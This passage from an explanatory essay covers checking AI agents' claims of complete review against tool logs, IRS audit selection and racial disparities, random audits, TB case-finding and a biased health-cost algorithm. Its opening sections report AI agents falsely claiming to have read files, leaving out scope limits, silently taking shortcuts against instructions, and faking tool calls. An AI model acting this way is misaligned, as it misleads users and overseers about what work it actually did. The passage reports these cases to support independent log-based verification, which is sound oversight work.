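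This reply works well for false claims, because an agent can skip any file as long as it doesn't claim to have read it. It works less well for omissions. The GPT-5.6-terra audit's description of its scope was accurate but incomplete, and some readers wouldn't call it misleading, although the prompt had asked about scope and a quarter of the files is a lot to leave out. Readers who reject the omission category can count only the explicit false claims, which occurred in 52.8 percent of incomplete runs.

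The objection doesn't apply when the user asks for everything. In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) gave newer models collections of up to 291,000 documents and asked for every match, such as every medical paper that reports a certain drug reaction. In one run, GPT-6.1-Sol had to find every statement that contradicted an accompanying passage. It read a small sample, wrote rules that looked for negations, dates and other cues, and ran them over the whole collection. About 99 percent of the documents never entered its context, but it still found 2,057 of roughly 11,600 contradictions, including 1,523 in documents it hadn't read.

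Rules like these systematically miss some cases. In another task, GPT-6-Astra used a rule that checked whether a claim's words appeared in the evidence. One false claim had swapped two reviewers' ratings, and the rule discarded it because both numbers appeared in the evidence.

On collections cut to half size, the two GPT models found 63 and 70 percent of the matches on average, and 184 of their 200 final messages didn't mention that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5, which usually split the documents among subagents, found 82 percent. Its final messages mentioned possible gaps in 72 of 100 runs and some limitation of its method in another 27. Disclosure has therefore improved in at least one newer model, though the models also ran in different tools. Full coverage need not be expensive. A cheap model that read every document found 81 percent of the matches for $29, compared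 with $317 for Opus 5.5, but it returned more false matches.

### Checking the log against a list

The wording of a report is poor evidence of how an agent worked. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told older models to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten sessions but used a shortcut each time. Nine people who read only the models' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a model had complied.

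Coverage figures should therefore come from the log that the tool-running software writes as the agent works. The agent must not be able to alter this log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an AI evaluation group, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Logs are often too long for people to read, so *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes short summaries that link each item to a step in the log. For coverage, a program could print the names of the unread files.

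To check a claim of full review, the program needs a list of what the agent should have read. The log of the GPT-5.6-terra audit lists 75 files, and someone has to compare it with the folder's contents to find the other 25. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that declared a spreadsheet finished after filling in 8 of 21 conference cities. An automatic check rejected the claim because the check specified which cells had to be filled. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) applies a stricter standard than OverclaimBench to a model that judges other agents' work. The software accepts the model's answer only after it has read every required file in full, and search excerpts don't count.

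Whoever writes the list of what to review decides what full coverage means. In another run of the security audit, GPT-5.6-luna touched all 100 files and reported all four defects. It also noted that the service's infrastructure and runtime configuration were outside the folder. It had covered the whole folder, but not everything that affects the service's security. OSS-Fuzz's coverage figures for Poppler similarly left out a library that was never in the build. Sometimes people shorten the list on purpose. GitHub lets administrators exclude files from its AI assistant Copilot, whose code reviews then skip them. The log of such a review could show that Copilot read every file it had access to, so anyone relying on the log also needs to see the exclusions.

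## Tax audits chosen by formula and tax audits chosen at random

Comparing an agent's log with a list of files shows which files the agent skipped, but someone has to open those files to find out whether they contain defects. Opening a random sample of them gives an idea of how common defects are in the rest. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has done something similar with tax returns since 2001. It audits hundreds of thousands of returns a year because it expects to find errors in them, and a few thousand more that it picks at random. Researchers have used the random audits to work out why the agency audits Black taxpayers several times as often as other people.

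### How the IRS picks returns

Americans filed about 148 million individual returns for 2014. The IRS chose 780,627 of them, or about one in 190, for "operational audits", which are meant to find unpaid tax and invalid claims. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection as far as the agency's confidentiality rules allow. Some audit programmes rank returns by expected total error, and examiners read the highest-ranked returns to decide which issues to pursue. Other programmes target one kind of error.

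Many audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers with low or moderate wages, worth up to $6,143 in 2014. A system called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns. It applies rules and risk scores to the return and to records of births and child custody, and no human reviews its choices. The high audit rate for these returns goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for stricter enforcement.

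The IRS conducts 94 percent of its audits of EITC claimants by mail, and in about two-thirds of cases it holds back the refund until the audit ends. If the taxpayer doesn't answer, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Some of the overclaims recorded in these audits may therefore be valid claims by people who never replied.

The random audits, known as research audits, numbered about 14,000 a year in the early 2010s. The IRS sorts returns into groups by income, type of work and credits claimed, and picks at random within each group. An examiner then checks nearly every line. The agency uses the results to train its selection formulas, to produce legally required estimates of improper payments, and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. The gap averaged $496 billion a year in 2014–2016, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the Government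 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Operational audits can't provide this estimate directly because the IRS picks those returns for looking suspicious.

### Estimating audit rates without knowing race

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer is Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then used these probabilities to calculate the racial gap in audit rates in two ways.

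Suppose half of all taxpayers have a 20 percent chance of being Black and the other half have an 80 percent chance. Suppose also that the IRS audits 0.6 percent of the first half and 1.2 percent of the second.

- The probabilistic method counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to the probability. It gives audit rates of 1.08 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.72 percent for others, a gap of 0.36 percentage points.
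- The linear method draws a straight line through the two audit rates and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. It gives 1.4 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.4 percent for others, a gap of 1 percentage point.

The probabilistic method is right if, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black and non-Black taxpayers equally often. If it audits the Black taxpayers in such a group more often, the method underestimates the racial gap in audit rates. The linear method is right if, among taxpayers of the same race, the audit rate doesn't depend on that probability. But the names and neighbourhoods used to estimate the probability may also reflect things like poverty. If this leads to more audits for people with higher probabilities, the method overestimates the gap.

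In symbols, let Y be 1 for an audited taxpayer and 0 otherwise, let B be 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 otherwise, let b be the estimated probability, and let D be the true gap. With large samples, the two methods give:

probabilistic gap = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

linear gap = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. Elzayn and colleagues checked whether they were by matching about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Both were positive, among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. North Carolina may not be typical of the country, but records from six other states gave similar results.

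Nationally, the probabilistic method gives audit rates of 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The linear method gives a gap of 1.34 percentage points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of non-Black taxpayers. Elzayn and colleagues found comparable gaps for four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

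### Overclaimed credits or unpaid tax

In the main calculation, 70 to 73 percent of the gap comes from different audit rates among people who claim the EITC, where the IRS audits Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Other ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere between 32 and 83 percent. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people.

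The selection software has no information about race, so Elzayn and colleagues rule out different treatment of identical returns as the main cause. They looked instead at what the software searches for, by simulating other scores on the EITC returns in the random sample. The full sample contained nearly 72,000 audits of all kinds from 2010 to 2014. Examiners had already reviewed all of these returns, so the researchers knew what each simulated audit would find. The table shows the results when each score selects 1.45 percent of claimants, the share the IRS audited. The table's audit rates come from the probabilistic method.

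| Returns with the largest | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax | Wrongly claimed dependants | Underreported business income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33% | 31% |
| Actual credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 80% | 27% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 4% | 84% |
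| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27% | 86% |
| IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | | | |

The rows for actual amounts are benchmarks, since the IRS can't know these amounts before an audit. The score that predicts overclaimed credits gives almost the same racial gap as the IRS's real selection of audits. When the score predicts total underreported tax instead, the gap reverses. A health-care algorithm that used patients' costs as a proxy for illness produced racial disparities in a similar way.

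The reversal happens because the two scores lead to different kinds of error. A credit's maximum value limits how much anyone can overclaim, while hidden business income has no such limit. Some EITC claimants earn a lot from a business but report so little that they appear to qualify, and the ones who hide the most are disproportionately non-Black. Wrongly claimed dependants are more common on Black claimants' returns, at about 27 percent compared with 16 percent. The rules probably contribute, because someone living with an unmarried partner can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

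Even if the IRS could identify the largest overclaims perfectly, the gap among claimants would still be 1.08 points, a little over half of the actual 1.96. Much of the rest probably comes from prediction errors. For example, birth records for children on Black taxpayers' returns are more likely to lack information about the father, which makes a valid claim harder to verify. Better data could shrink this part of the gap, but the 1.08 points would remain as long as the IRS prioritises credits. Congress sets the eligibility rules and the budget, but it does not require the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax.

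Scoring returns by total underreporting instead of overclaimed credits would make audits much more expensive. An audit of an EITC return with more than $25,000 in business receipts costs the IRS an average of $369.70 in examiners' time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. The switch would raise the share of audits that go to returns with substantial business income from 3 to 93 percent. Weighting the two average costs by these shares gives a rough cost per audit of $345, up from about $33. The tax detected per audit would rise from about $6,000 to $10,200.

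The extra spending looks worthwhile if the IRS can get the money, since about $310 more in examiners' time would detect about $4,200 more tax. The choice is harder with a fixed budget, because the agency could do only about one business audit in place of every ten credit audits, and those ten would detect more tax than one average business audit. However, the IRS would presumably choose the most promising business returns to audit. Elzayn and colleagues report that their overall pattern changed little when they took costs into account in selecting audits.

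Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from people above the 90th income percentile and $5 from people below the median.

### Weighting unequal chances

Even in its random audits, the IRS selects returns from some groups at higher rates than others, so a plain average of the results would be wrong. The standard correction, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, weights each audited case by one over its probability of selection.

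Suppose a tax agency gives 1,000 returns a high score and 9,000 a low score. It audits a random 20 percent of the high-scoring returns and finds an average adjustment of $5,000. It also audits a random 1 percent of the low-scoring returns and finds an average adjustment of $300.

| Group | Audits | Total found | Weight | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High score | 200 | $1,000,000 | 5 | $5,000,000 |
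| Low score | 90 | $27,000 | 100 | $2,700,000 |

The weighted totals add up to $7.7 million, or an average of $770 for each of the 10,000 returns. The unweighted mean for the 290 audited returns is about $3,541, more than four times as high, because most of the audits went to the high-score group.

The method works because a return with a 1 percent chance of selection appears in one sample out of a hundred on average, and counts a hundred times when it does. Each return therefore counts once on average, provided it has some chance of selection. If the agency never audited low-score returns, no weighting could account for their $2.7 million, and the estimate would fall to $500 per return.

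Large weights also make the estimate volatile. If one of the 90 low-score audits turned up an extra $50,000, the estimate would rise by $500 per return. An agency can reduce this volatility by auditing more low-score returns, but those audits usually bring in less money.

Weighting can't correct for errors that the examiner overlooks. The random audits for 2014–2016 pointed to $145 billion a year in underreporting by individuals. According to GAO, the IRS raised this to $278 billion by estimating what its best examiners would have found. Even that may be too low, because specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the regular examiners when they reviewed a sample of returns with incomes above $30 million. The random audits also cover only filed returns, so they leave out people who never file, who account for about $39 billion of the annual tax gap.

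### Learning only from past finds

A search guided only by its own results can keep confirming its starting assumptions. Suppose a tax agency audits 60 builders and 40 shopkeepers, and 30 percent of each group have made errors. If the agency finds these 18 builders and 12 shopkeepers and divides the next year's audits in the same proportion, it will again audit 60 builders and 40 shopkeepers. After ten years of this, it will have caught 180 builders and 120 shopkeepers, which seems to justify auditing more builders, although the two groups are equally likely to make errors.

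Dividing the number of errors found by the number of audits would show that the rates are equal, but a search that uses rates can go wrong too. Suppose the agency audits five taxi drivers, a group that also has a 30 percent error rate. There is about a one in six chance that all five audits find nothing. If the agency then audits only the groups with the highest observed rates, it will never audit taxi drivers again, so it won't learn that their error rate is as high as the others'.

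*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem by modelling patrols as draws from an urn whose coloured balls represent districts. The police go to the district whose colour is drawn, and if they discover a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. A district with only slightly more crime than another ends up with nearly all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. The proposed remedy, which resembles Horvitz-Thompson weighting, gives a discovery less weight if the police were already likely to be in that district.

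The IRS avoids much of the problem by training its main ranking formula, the Discriminant Function, only on random audits, but this leaves out the results of hundreds of thousands of operational audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved results. Working with the IRS, they also asked whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap.

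### One selection rule for revenue and measurement

Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, favours returns with high predicted adjustments while keeping the selection random:

1. A model trained on past audits predicts the adjustment for every return.
2. A formula turns each prediction into a priority. One setting controls how steeply the priority rises with the prediction.
3. The software groups returns with similar priorities into bins.
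4. It draws a bin, with a chance proportional to the bin's average priority, and picks a return at random from that bin. It repeats this until the audit budget runs out.
5. After the audits, it applies Horvitz-Thompson weights to estimate the average adjustment for the whole population.

With a gentle setting, this comes close to a simple random sample. With a steep one, most audits go to the top bin.

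Henderson and colleagues tested Adaptive Bin Sampling (ABS) on random audits from 2006 to 2014, treating them as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year the software chose 600 returns from more than 10,000, using 500 pieces of information about each return. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so the first two years' choices were random. They ran the test on 20 subsets of the data. The table compares ABS with other methods, including a greedy one that always picks the returns with the highest predictions.

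| Method | Adjustments found | Bias of population estimate | Spread between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ABS, revenue setting | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| ABS, steadier setting | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

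ABS found more than three times as much as random selection and nearly as much as the greedy method. The gap between ABS and the greedy method may be due to chance, since their confidence intervals overlap. The greedy method's estimate of the population average was off by 16.4 percent, because the model behind it was trained mostly on returns with high predictions. Adding a small share of random audits cut this bias to 6.1 percent.

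However, an unbiased method can still be far off in any single run. The greedy method with some random audits gave the most accurate estimates on this test. Its typical error, which combines bias and spread, was 10 percent, compared with about 19 percent for the greedy method alone and 25 to 31 percent for ABS. The argument for ABS is that its error shrinks with more audits and that the IRS could calculate its likely size, whereas an agency can't measure its model's bias without knowing the true answer. Henderson and colleagues consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public uses.

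Methods that found more money also tended to select people with higher incomes, which fits Elzayn and colleagues' results. The test did not deduct the cost of each audit, so it can't show which method would raise the most money after expenses.

### The burden on people who did nothing wrong

Random audits take up the time of many people whose returns are correct. In Henderson and colleagues' test, 53 percent of randomly chosen audits found less than $200. At that rate, a programme of 14,000 random audits a year would put about 7,400 such people through a nearly line-by-line examination. Henderson and colleagues add that an audit that finds nothing can seem unfair and may make people less compliant afterwards.

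The type of audit also seems to matter. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that face-to-face audits generally improve later compliance strongly, while audits by post sometimes reduce it. The IRS's savings from cheap postal audits may therefore be smaller than they appear.

The strongest reason to accept the burden of random audits is that they can improve targeting and so spare other people needless audits. A random sample of 14,000 covers about one return in 10,000, while operational audits are more than fifty times as common. If better targeting cut the share of operational audits that find nothing by one percentage point, about 7,800 fewer people would face such an audit each year. That is slightly more than the number of compliant people in the random sample, although a random audit is usually more work for the taxpayer than a letter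 about one credit.

Random audits also spread the burden more evenly. Among unmarried men who claim the EITC and have dependants, the IRS audit rate is more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men. Compliant people in that group already face a far higher risk of an audit than they would under random sampling.

### What the IRS has changed

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that internal work had confirmed the general findings, and that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits focused on certain refundable credits, including the EITC, in fiscal year 2024 (IRS, 2023). The IRS had also changed how its risk scores use information about where children live, and was testing two other ways to select EITC returns. A year later, the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity (2024) reported that IRS researchers had made significant progress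 in filling in missing data about parents. These steps address both the choice of target and the prediction errors.

Meanwhile, GAO reports that the random sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and that the IRS expects it to stay at around 4,000. The IRS attributes the cut to declining resources. It began using AI models to choose returns for the sample with tax year 2019 and has since dropped the traditional method. For 2021, it drew 1,500 returns at random from groups that the models had formed, giving every return some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax.

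The old sample included more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, and the new one has included fewer than 500. All else equal, the margin of error for these returns would be more than twice as large. The IRS is looking for ways to fill such gaps with data from operational audits, but these methods would have to correct for how the IRS chose which returns to audit.

GAO recommended in 2024 that the IRS document and evaluate the new models. By August 2025 the IRS had completed three of GAO's six recommendations, mostly by improving its documentation. But in May 2025 IRS officials said they had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

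Staff cuts have made this work harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS's research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, the agency had almost 10,000 fewer auditing and collections staff in January 2026 than in fiscal 2024, and audit revenue fell by 35 percent in fiscal 2025, to $6.5 billion. Particle News' *GAO Finds IRS Staff Cuts Jeopardize AI Program* cites an official's warning that one audit-selection model may stop, partly because fewer audits mean less training data.

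The IRS may also face pressure to audit more credits again. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* that the share of refundable credits paid improperly rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. Repeating Elzayn and colleagues' calculation on recent returns would show whether the racial gap has narrowed since 2023, and would require only audit records and estimated probabilities of race. Explaining any change would be harder because it would require random audits of EITC returns.

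## Finding undiagnosed patients

The IRS receives a return from most of the people it might audit, but a health service often has no record of the people it most needs to find, because someone who is ill may never have seen a doctor. Looking for these people is called case-finding. For tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial disease that usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air, the success of case-finding depends heavily on where the health service looks. Governments have also tested large random samples of their populations for TB, and the results of case-finding can be checked against those surveys.

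### Waiting for patients or going out to look

In passive case-finding, a clinic waits for people to come in and tests those with suspicious symptoms, typically a cough lasting two weeks or more. The target list is whoever comes in, and their symptoms serve as the score. *Finding and treating both tuberculosis disease and latent infection* lists reasons this misses people. Some with classic symptoms never seek care, and others can't afford it, fear the stigma, or get a test that isn't sensitive enough.

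In active case-finding, health workers go out and offer tests. They have mostly offered them to high-risk groups, such as prisoners, people with HIV, workers exposed to silica dust, and those who live with a TB patient. This uses tests efficiently because p, the chance of finding something, is higher in these groups. But Horsburgh, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoping review of community-wide screening to break the chain of TB transmission* that each of the usual risk groups accounts for only 3.5 to 20 percent of people with TB. A programme that found every case in one of these groups would still miss at least four-fifths of people with the disease.

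### The 2.2 million missing patients

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.6 million people developed TB in 2025 and 1.13 million died of it. Health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million new patients, or 79 percent of the estimated total, according to *WHO report* (Smith, 2026). The remaining 2.2 million or so include people nobody diagnosed and people whose doctors treated them without telling the authorities, which is common in countries with large private health sectors.

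Nobody counted the 10.6 million. WHO described four methods for estimating new cases in its 2021 account of its methods:

- It uses national prevalence surveys, which test a random sample of the population.
- In high-income countries, it takes the reported cases and adds a standard allowance for those missed.
- Some countries carry out inventory studies, which compare the national register with other records of TB patients.
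- Elsewhere, it combines reported cases with experts' opinions about how many go undetected.

For 2016, WHO relied on surveys for 24 countries with 68 percent of the world's new cases, and on expert opinion for 54 countries with 17 percent.

A survey counts the people who have TB at one time (prevalence), while the 10.6 million is the number who develop it during a year (incidence). If the situation is fairly stable, the two are related by

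incidence ≈ prevalence / average duration of the disease

Suppose a survey finds TB in 300 of every 100,000 people. If the disease lasts 18 months on average before treatment, recovery or death, about 200 people per 100,000 develop it each year. If it lasts two years, about 150 do. A survey that tests each person once can't measure the duration, so the estimate of new cases depends on an assumed duration.

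The gap between estimated and reported patients is much less certain than the estimated total. If the estimate of 10.6 million were 10 percent too high or too low, the gap would change by about 1.1 million, or roughly half. Large changes in the share of patients identified and reported are easier to trust than small ones. WHO put that share at only 60 percent in 2021, during the pandemic, so health services do seem to have recovered substantially. The rise from 78 percent in 2024 to 79 percent in 2025 could easily be an error in the estimate.

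Most of the missing patients probably live in a few countries. India has about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases and Indonesia another tenth (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*).

### Testing a random sample of a country

Much like a random tax audit, a prevalence survey helps estimate how many cases usually go undetected. WHO's *National TB prevalence surveys* (2022) counts 41 such surveys in 33 countries between 2000 and 2021. They have to be large because few people have TB at any one time, even in badly affected countries. India's first national survey included about 320,000 people.

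*Estimating the contribution of subclinical tuberculosis disease to transmission* describes the two steps that the surveys usually follow. First, everyone answers questions about symptoms and has a chest X-ray. Anyone who screens positive on either then gives sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs), which a laboratory tests for the bacteria by growing them or detecting their genetic material.

Vietnam's official TB treatment coverage, the share of new patients who get treatment, was 87 percent in 2018. After the country's second national survey, the estimate for 2019 was 57 percent, which meant that the national programme was failing to reach about 74,000 people, according to *Optimizing Active Tuberculosis Case Finding*. Coverage fell because the survey changed the estimate of how many people were falling ill, not because clinics had become worse. If the number of patients in treatment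 stayed about the same, that estimate must have risen by about half.

Part of the increase came from better tests. WHO notes that the second survey used more sensitive methods than the first did ten years earlier, and that prevalence had fallen when measured the same way. So survey results also depend on what the tests can detect.

Comparing surveys with clinic records also shows which patients the clinics miss. Suppose a survey finds TB in 300 men per 100,000, while clinics report 150 per 100,000 each year. The ratio is two years, which roughly indicates how long a man with TB waits to be diagnosed and reported. Surveys generally find a higher ratio among men than among women. Men also have more TB, typically two to four times as much, so WHO recommends making health services easier for them to use.

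### People with no symptoms to report

Tuberculosis (TB) surveys find many people with the disease whom a doctor would not have thought to test. *Subclinical tuberculosis disease* (Frascella, Odone and colleagues, 2020) reviewed all publicly available surveys since 1990. In the median survey, 50.4 percent of people with laboratory-confirmed TB had reported no symptoms that met the screening criteria, with a range of 36.1 to 79.7 percent across surveys.

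Some people in the symptom-free half may still have felt ill. Surveys often count only a cough of at least two weeks as a symptom, according to *Prevalence of subclinical pulmonary tuberculosis and its association with HIV*, so someone with night sweats or a ten-day cough could be recorded as having none. Stuck and colleagues (2024) separated these groups by pooling records of 602,863 people, of whom 1,944 had TB. More than 80 percent of those with TB had no persistent cough and more than 60 percent had no cough at all, but only a little over a quarter had no symptoms, according to CIDRAP's *More than 80% of TB patients lack persistent cough, study finds*. The 80 percent figure matters most for a clinic that tests only people with a persistent cough. A clinic that asked about every symptom could in principle catch most of these patients, if they came in.

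People with TB but no cough can also infect others. SPS's *Prevalence of subclinical pulmonary tuberculosis in adults in community settings* reports that about a quarter of them had enough bacteria in their sputum to see under a microscope, which suggests that they were infectious.

The surveys also miss some cases. Someone with no symptoms and a normal X-ray usually gives no sputum, so the survey can't find out whether they have TB. All the cases missed this way are symptom-free, so the 50.4 percent is probably too low. Frascella and colleagues found that X-rays picked up 89 percent of confirmed cases, but this probably overstates how well X-rays work, because a case that both the X-ray and the symptom questions missed would never have been confirmed. Surveys in Eritrea in 2005 and Bangladesh in 2008 avoided this problem by collecting sputum from every participant, which takes far more laboratory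 work. Most surveys also leave out children under 15, who make up about 11 percent of new cases.

### Screening everyone in Ca Mau

If symptoms are a poor guide, the obvious alternative is to test everybody. Marks, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Community-wide screening for tuberculosis in a high-prevalence setting*, tried this in Ca Mau, a province in the far south of Vietnam. They randomly assigned 60 small districts to screening and 60 to the usual passive approach. In the screening districts, teams went door to door once a year for three years, starting in 2014, and asked everyone aged 15 or over for a sputum sample, whether or not they felt ill. They tested the samples with Xpert, a machine that detects the DNA of TB bacteria within hours.

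In the fourth year the researchers tested people in both groups.

| | Screening districts | Other districts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People tested | 42,150 | 41,680 |
| People with TB | 53 | 94 |
| Per 100,000 | 126 | 226 |

TB was 44 percent less common in the screening districts (95 percent confidence interval, 22 to 60 percent). The teams achieved this even though only 42 percent of adults could produce sputum in a typical year.

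About 21,800 people gave sputum each year, for a total of some 65,500 samples over three years. Horsburgh and colleagues count 407 people diagnosed in that time, including those who went to a clinic on their own, so the teams ran at least 160 tests for every patient they found. *Optimizing Active Tuberculosis Case Finding* calls the approach extremely resource-intensive and notes that health programmes have often struggled to adopt such methods even when the evidence for them is strong.

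The 407 patients were about twice the number of people who had TB in the area when screening began, because people kept falling ill. Horsburgh and colleagues think the ratio of patients found to people who had TB at the start explains why some screening programmes work. They reviewed eight studies. In the five where TB clearly fell, this ratio was between 124 and 252 percent. In the other three it was 69 to 83 percent, and TB prevalence didn't detectably fall, although one of these programmes did reduce new infections.

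Eight studies are too few to establish a rule, especially when some of the comparisons are rough. In Blantyre, Malawi, the reported fall of more than 80 percent comes from comparing a national survey with a later survey of the city alone. Still, the failures had fairly obvious weaknesses. One trial in Zambia and South Africa relied on people bringing their sputum to collection points and screened 7 percent of the population. A later trial there went door to door but reached only 60 percent of adults and looked mainly for people with symptoms.

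### Choosing a threshold for an X-ray

Chest X-rays can reduce the number of sputum tests, and software can now read the X-rays where there are no radiologists. *The burden of subclinical TB in Nigeria* (Odume, Ogbudebe and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in six Nigerian states that screened people both for symptoms and with AI-read X-rays.

The developer trains such software on X-rays from people with and without TB. For each new image, the software produces a score, often between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the lungs look more like those of TB patients. The score is not a diagnosis, so the programme has to choose a threshold, and everyone who scores above it gets a sputum test.

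Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, 50 of whom have TB, and each sputum test costs $10 and is always right.

| Threshold | People tested | Patients found | Patients missed | Cost of sputum tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 300 | 30 | 20 | $3,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 42 | 8 | $10,000 |
| 0.3 | 3,000 | 48 | 2 | $30,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 finds 12 more patients for $7,000, or about $580 each. Lowering it to 0.3 finds another six for $20,000, or about $3,300 each. As in the first section, looking is worthwhile only while p × v exceeds c, so the programme should test people whose chance of having TB exceeds c / v. A programme that values finding a patient at $2,000 should test anyone whose chance is above 0.5 percent. People scoring between 0.5 and 0.7 have a 1.7 percent chance on average, and those between 0.3 and 0.5 have 0.3 percent, so of these three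 thresholds it should choose 0.5. A programme that values finding a patient at $5,000 should choose 0.3. Anyone who picks a threshold is therefore implicitly putting a value on finding a patient.

The software's maker often suggests a threshold, but the health programme can change it. When WHO first recommended such software in 2021, as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over, it set no universal threshold and advised programmes to calibrate the software locally. Local calibration makes sense because products use different scales, an update can shift the scores, and old TB scars are more common in some places than others. Qin and colleagues (2021) tried five products on X-rays from nearly 24,000 people at screening centres in Dhaka and found that each could halve the number of Xpert tests while still catching at least 90 percent of patients.

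In practice, the budget may well determine the threshold. Worldwide funding for TB reached $6.6 billion in 2025, which is 30 percent of the annual target for 2027, and Smith reports that money from international donors fell by 14 percent. That year, 41 percent of diagnosed patients did not get a recommended rapid test as their first test. A programme with 1,000 test cartridges for the 10,000 people in the example has to use a threshold of about 0.5, however much it values finding the other eight patients.

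Another WHO threshold matters at least as much. WHO supports screening whole communities only where more than 500 people in 100,000 have TB, based on cost-effectiveness. Horsburgh and colleagues object that screening has worked at much lower rates, including in a Chinese county where the rate was 84 per 100,000. In Ca Mau it was 389 in the first year of screening, so this rule would have excluded the site of the best-known successful trial. Screening can work in such places without being the best use of the money, but cheaper X-ray reading could justify a lower threshold.

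Programmes could check their own thresholds by testing a random sample of the people below them, but this is difficult when the disease is rare. With a threshold of 0.5, the programme above would leave 9,000 people untested, including eight with TB. If it tested a random 450 of them, it would find none of the eight about two times in three. If it found one, its weighted estimate would be 20 missed patients. It would need to pool results from many sites to learn much, which is also why national surveys are so large.

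### Predicted cost in place of illness

A score can predict the wrong thing even when its threshold is sensible. The best-known example in medicine comes from American programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm that chose patients for such a programme at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm flagged everyone in the top 3 percent of scores for enrolment and referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider them for the programme.

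The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care in the following year as a proxy for need. Sicker people generally cost more, and insurers already have the data. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in large part because they had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of its cost predictions would not have revealed the problem.

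Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those above the enrolment threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5 percent if the programme kept replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. Changing what the algorithm predicts has a smaller effect, though people often cite the 46.5 percent figure as the effect of fixing the algorithm. When the researchers trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top group with a model that predicted costs and 26.7 percent with one that predicted active chronic conditions.

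The researchers told the developer, which reproduced the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they built a version that combined predictions of health and cost, and it removed 84 percent of the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, telling it to stop using the algorithm unless it could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring health-care providers to look for decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, so looking at inputs alone would have missed it.

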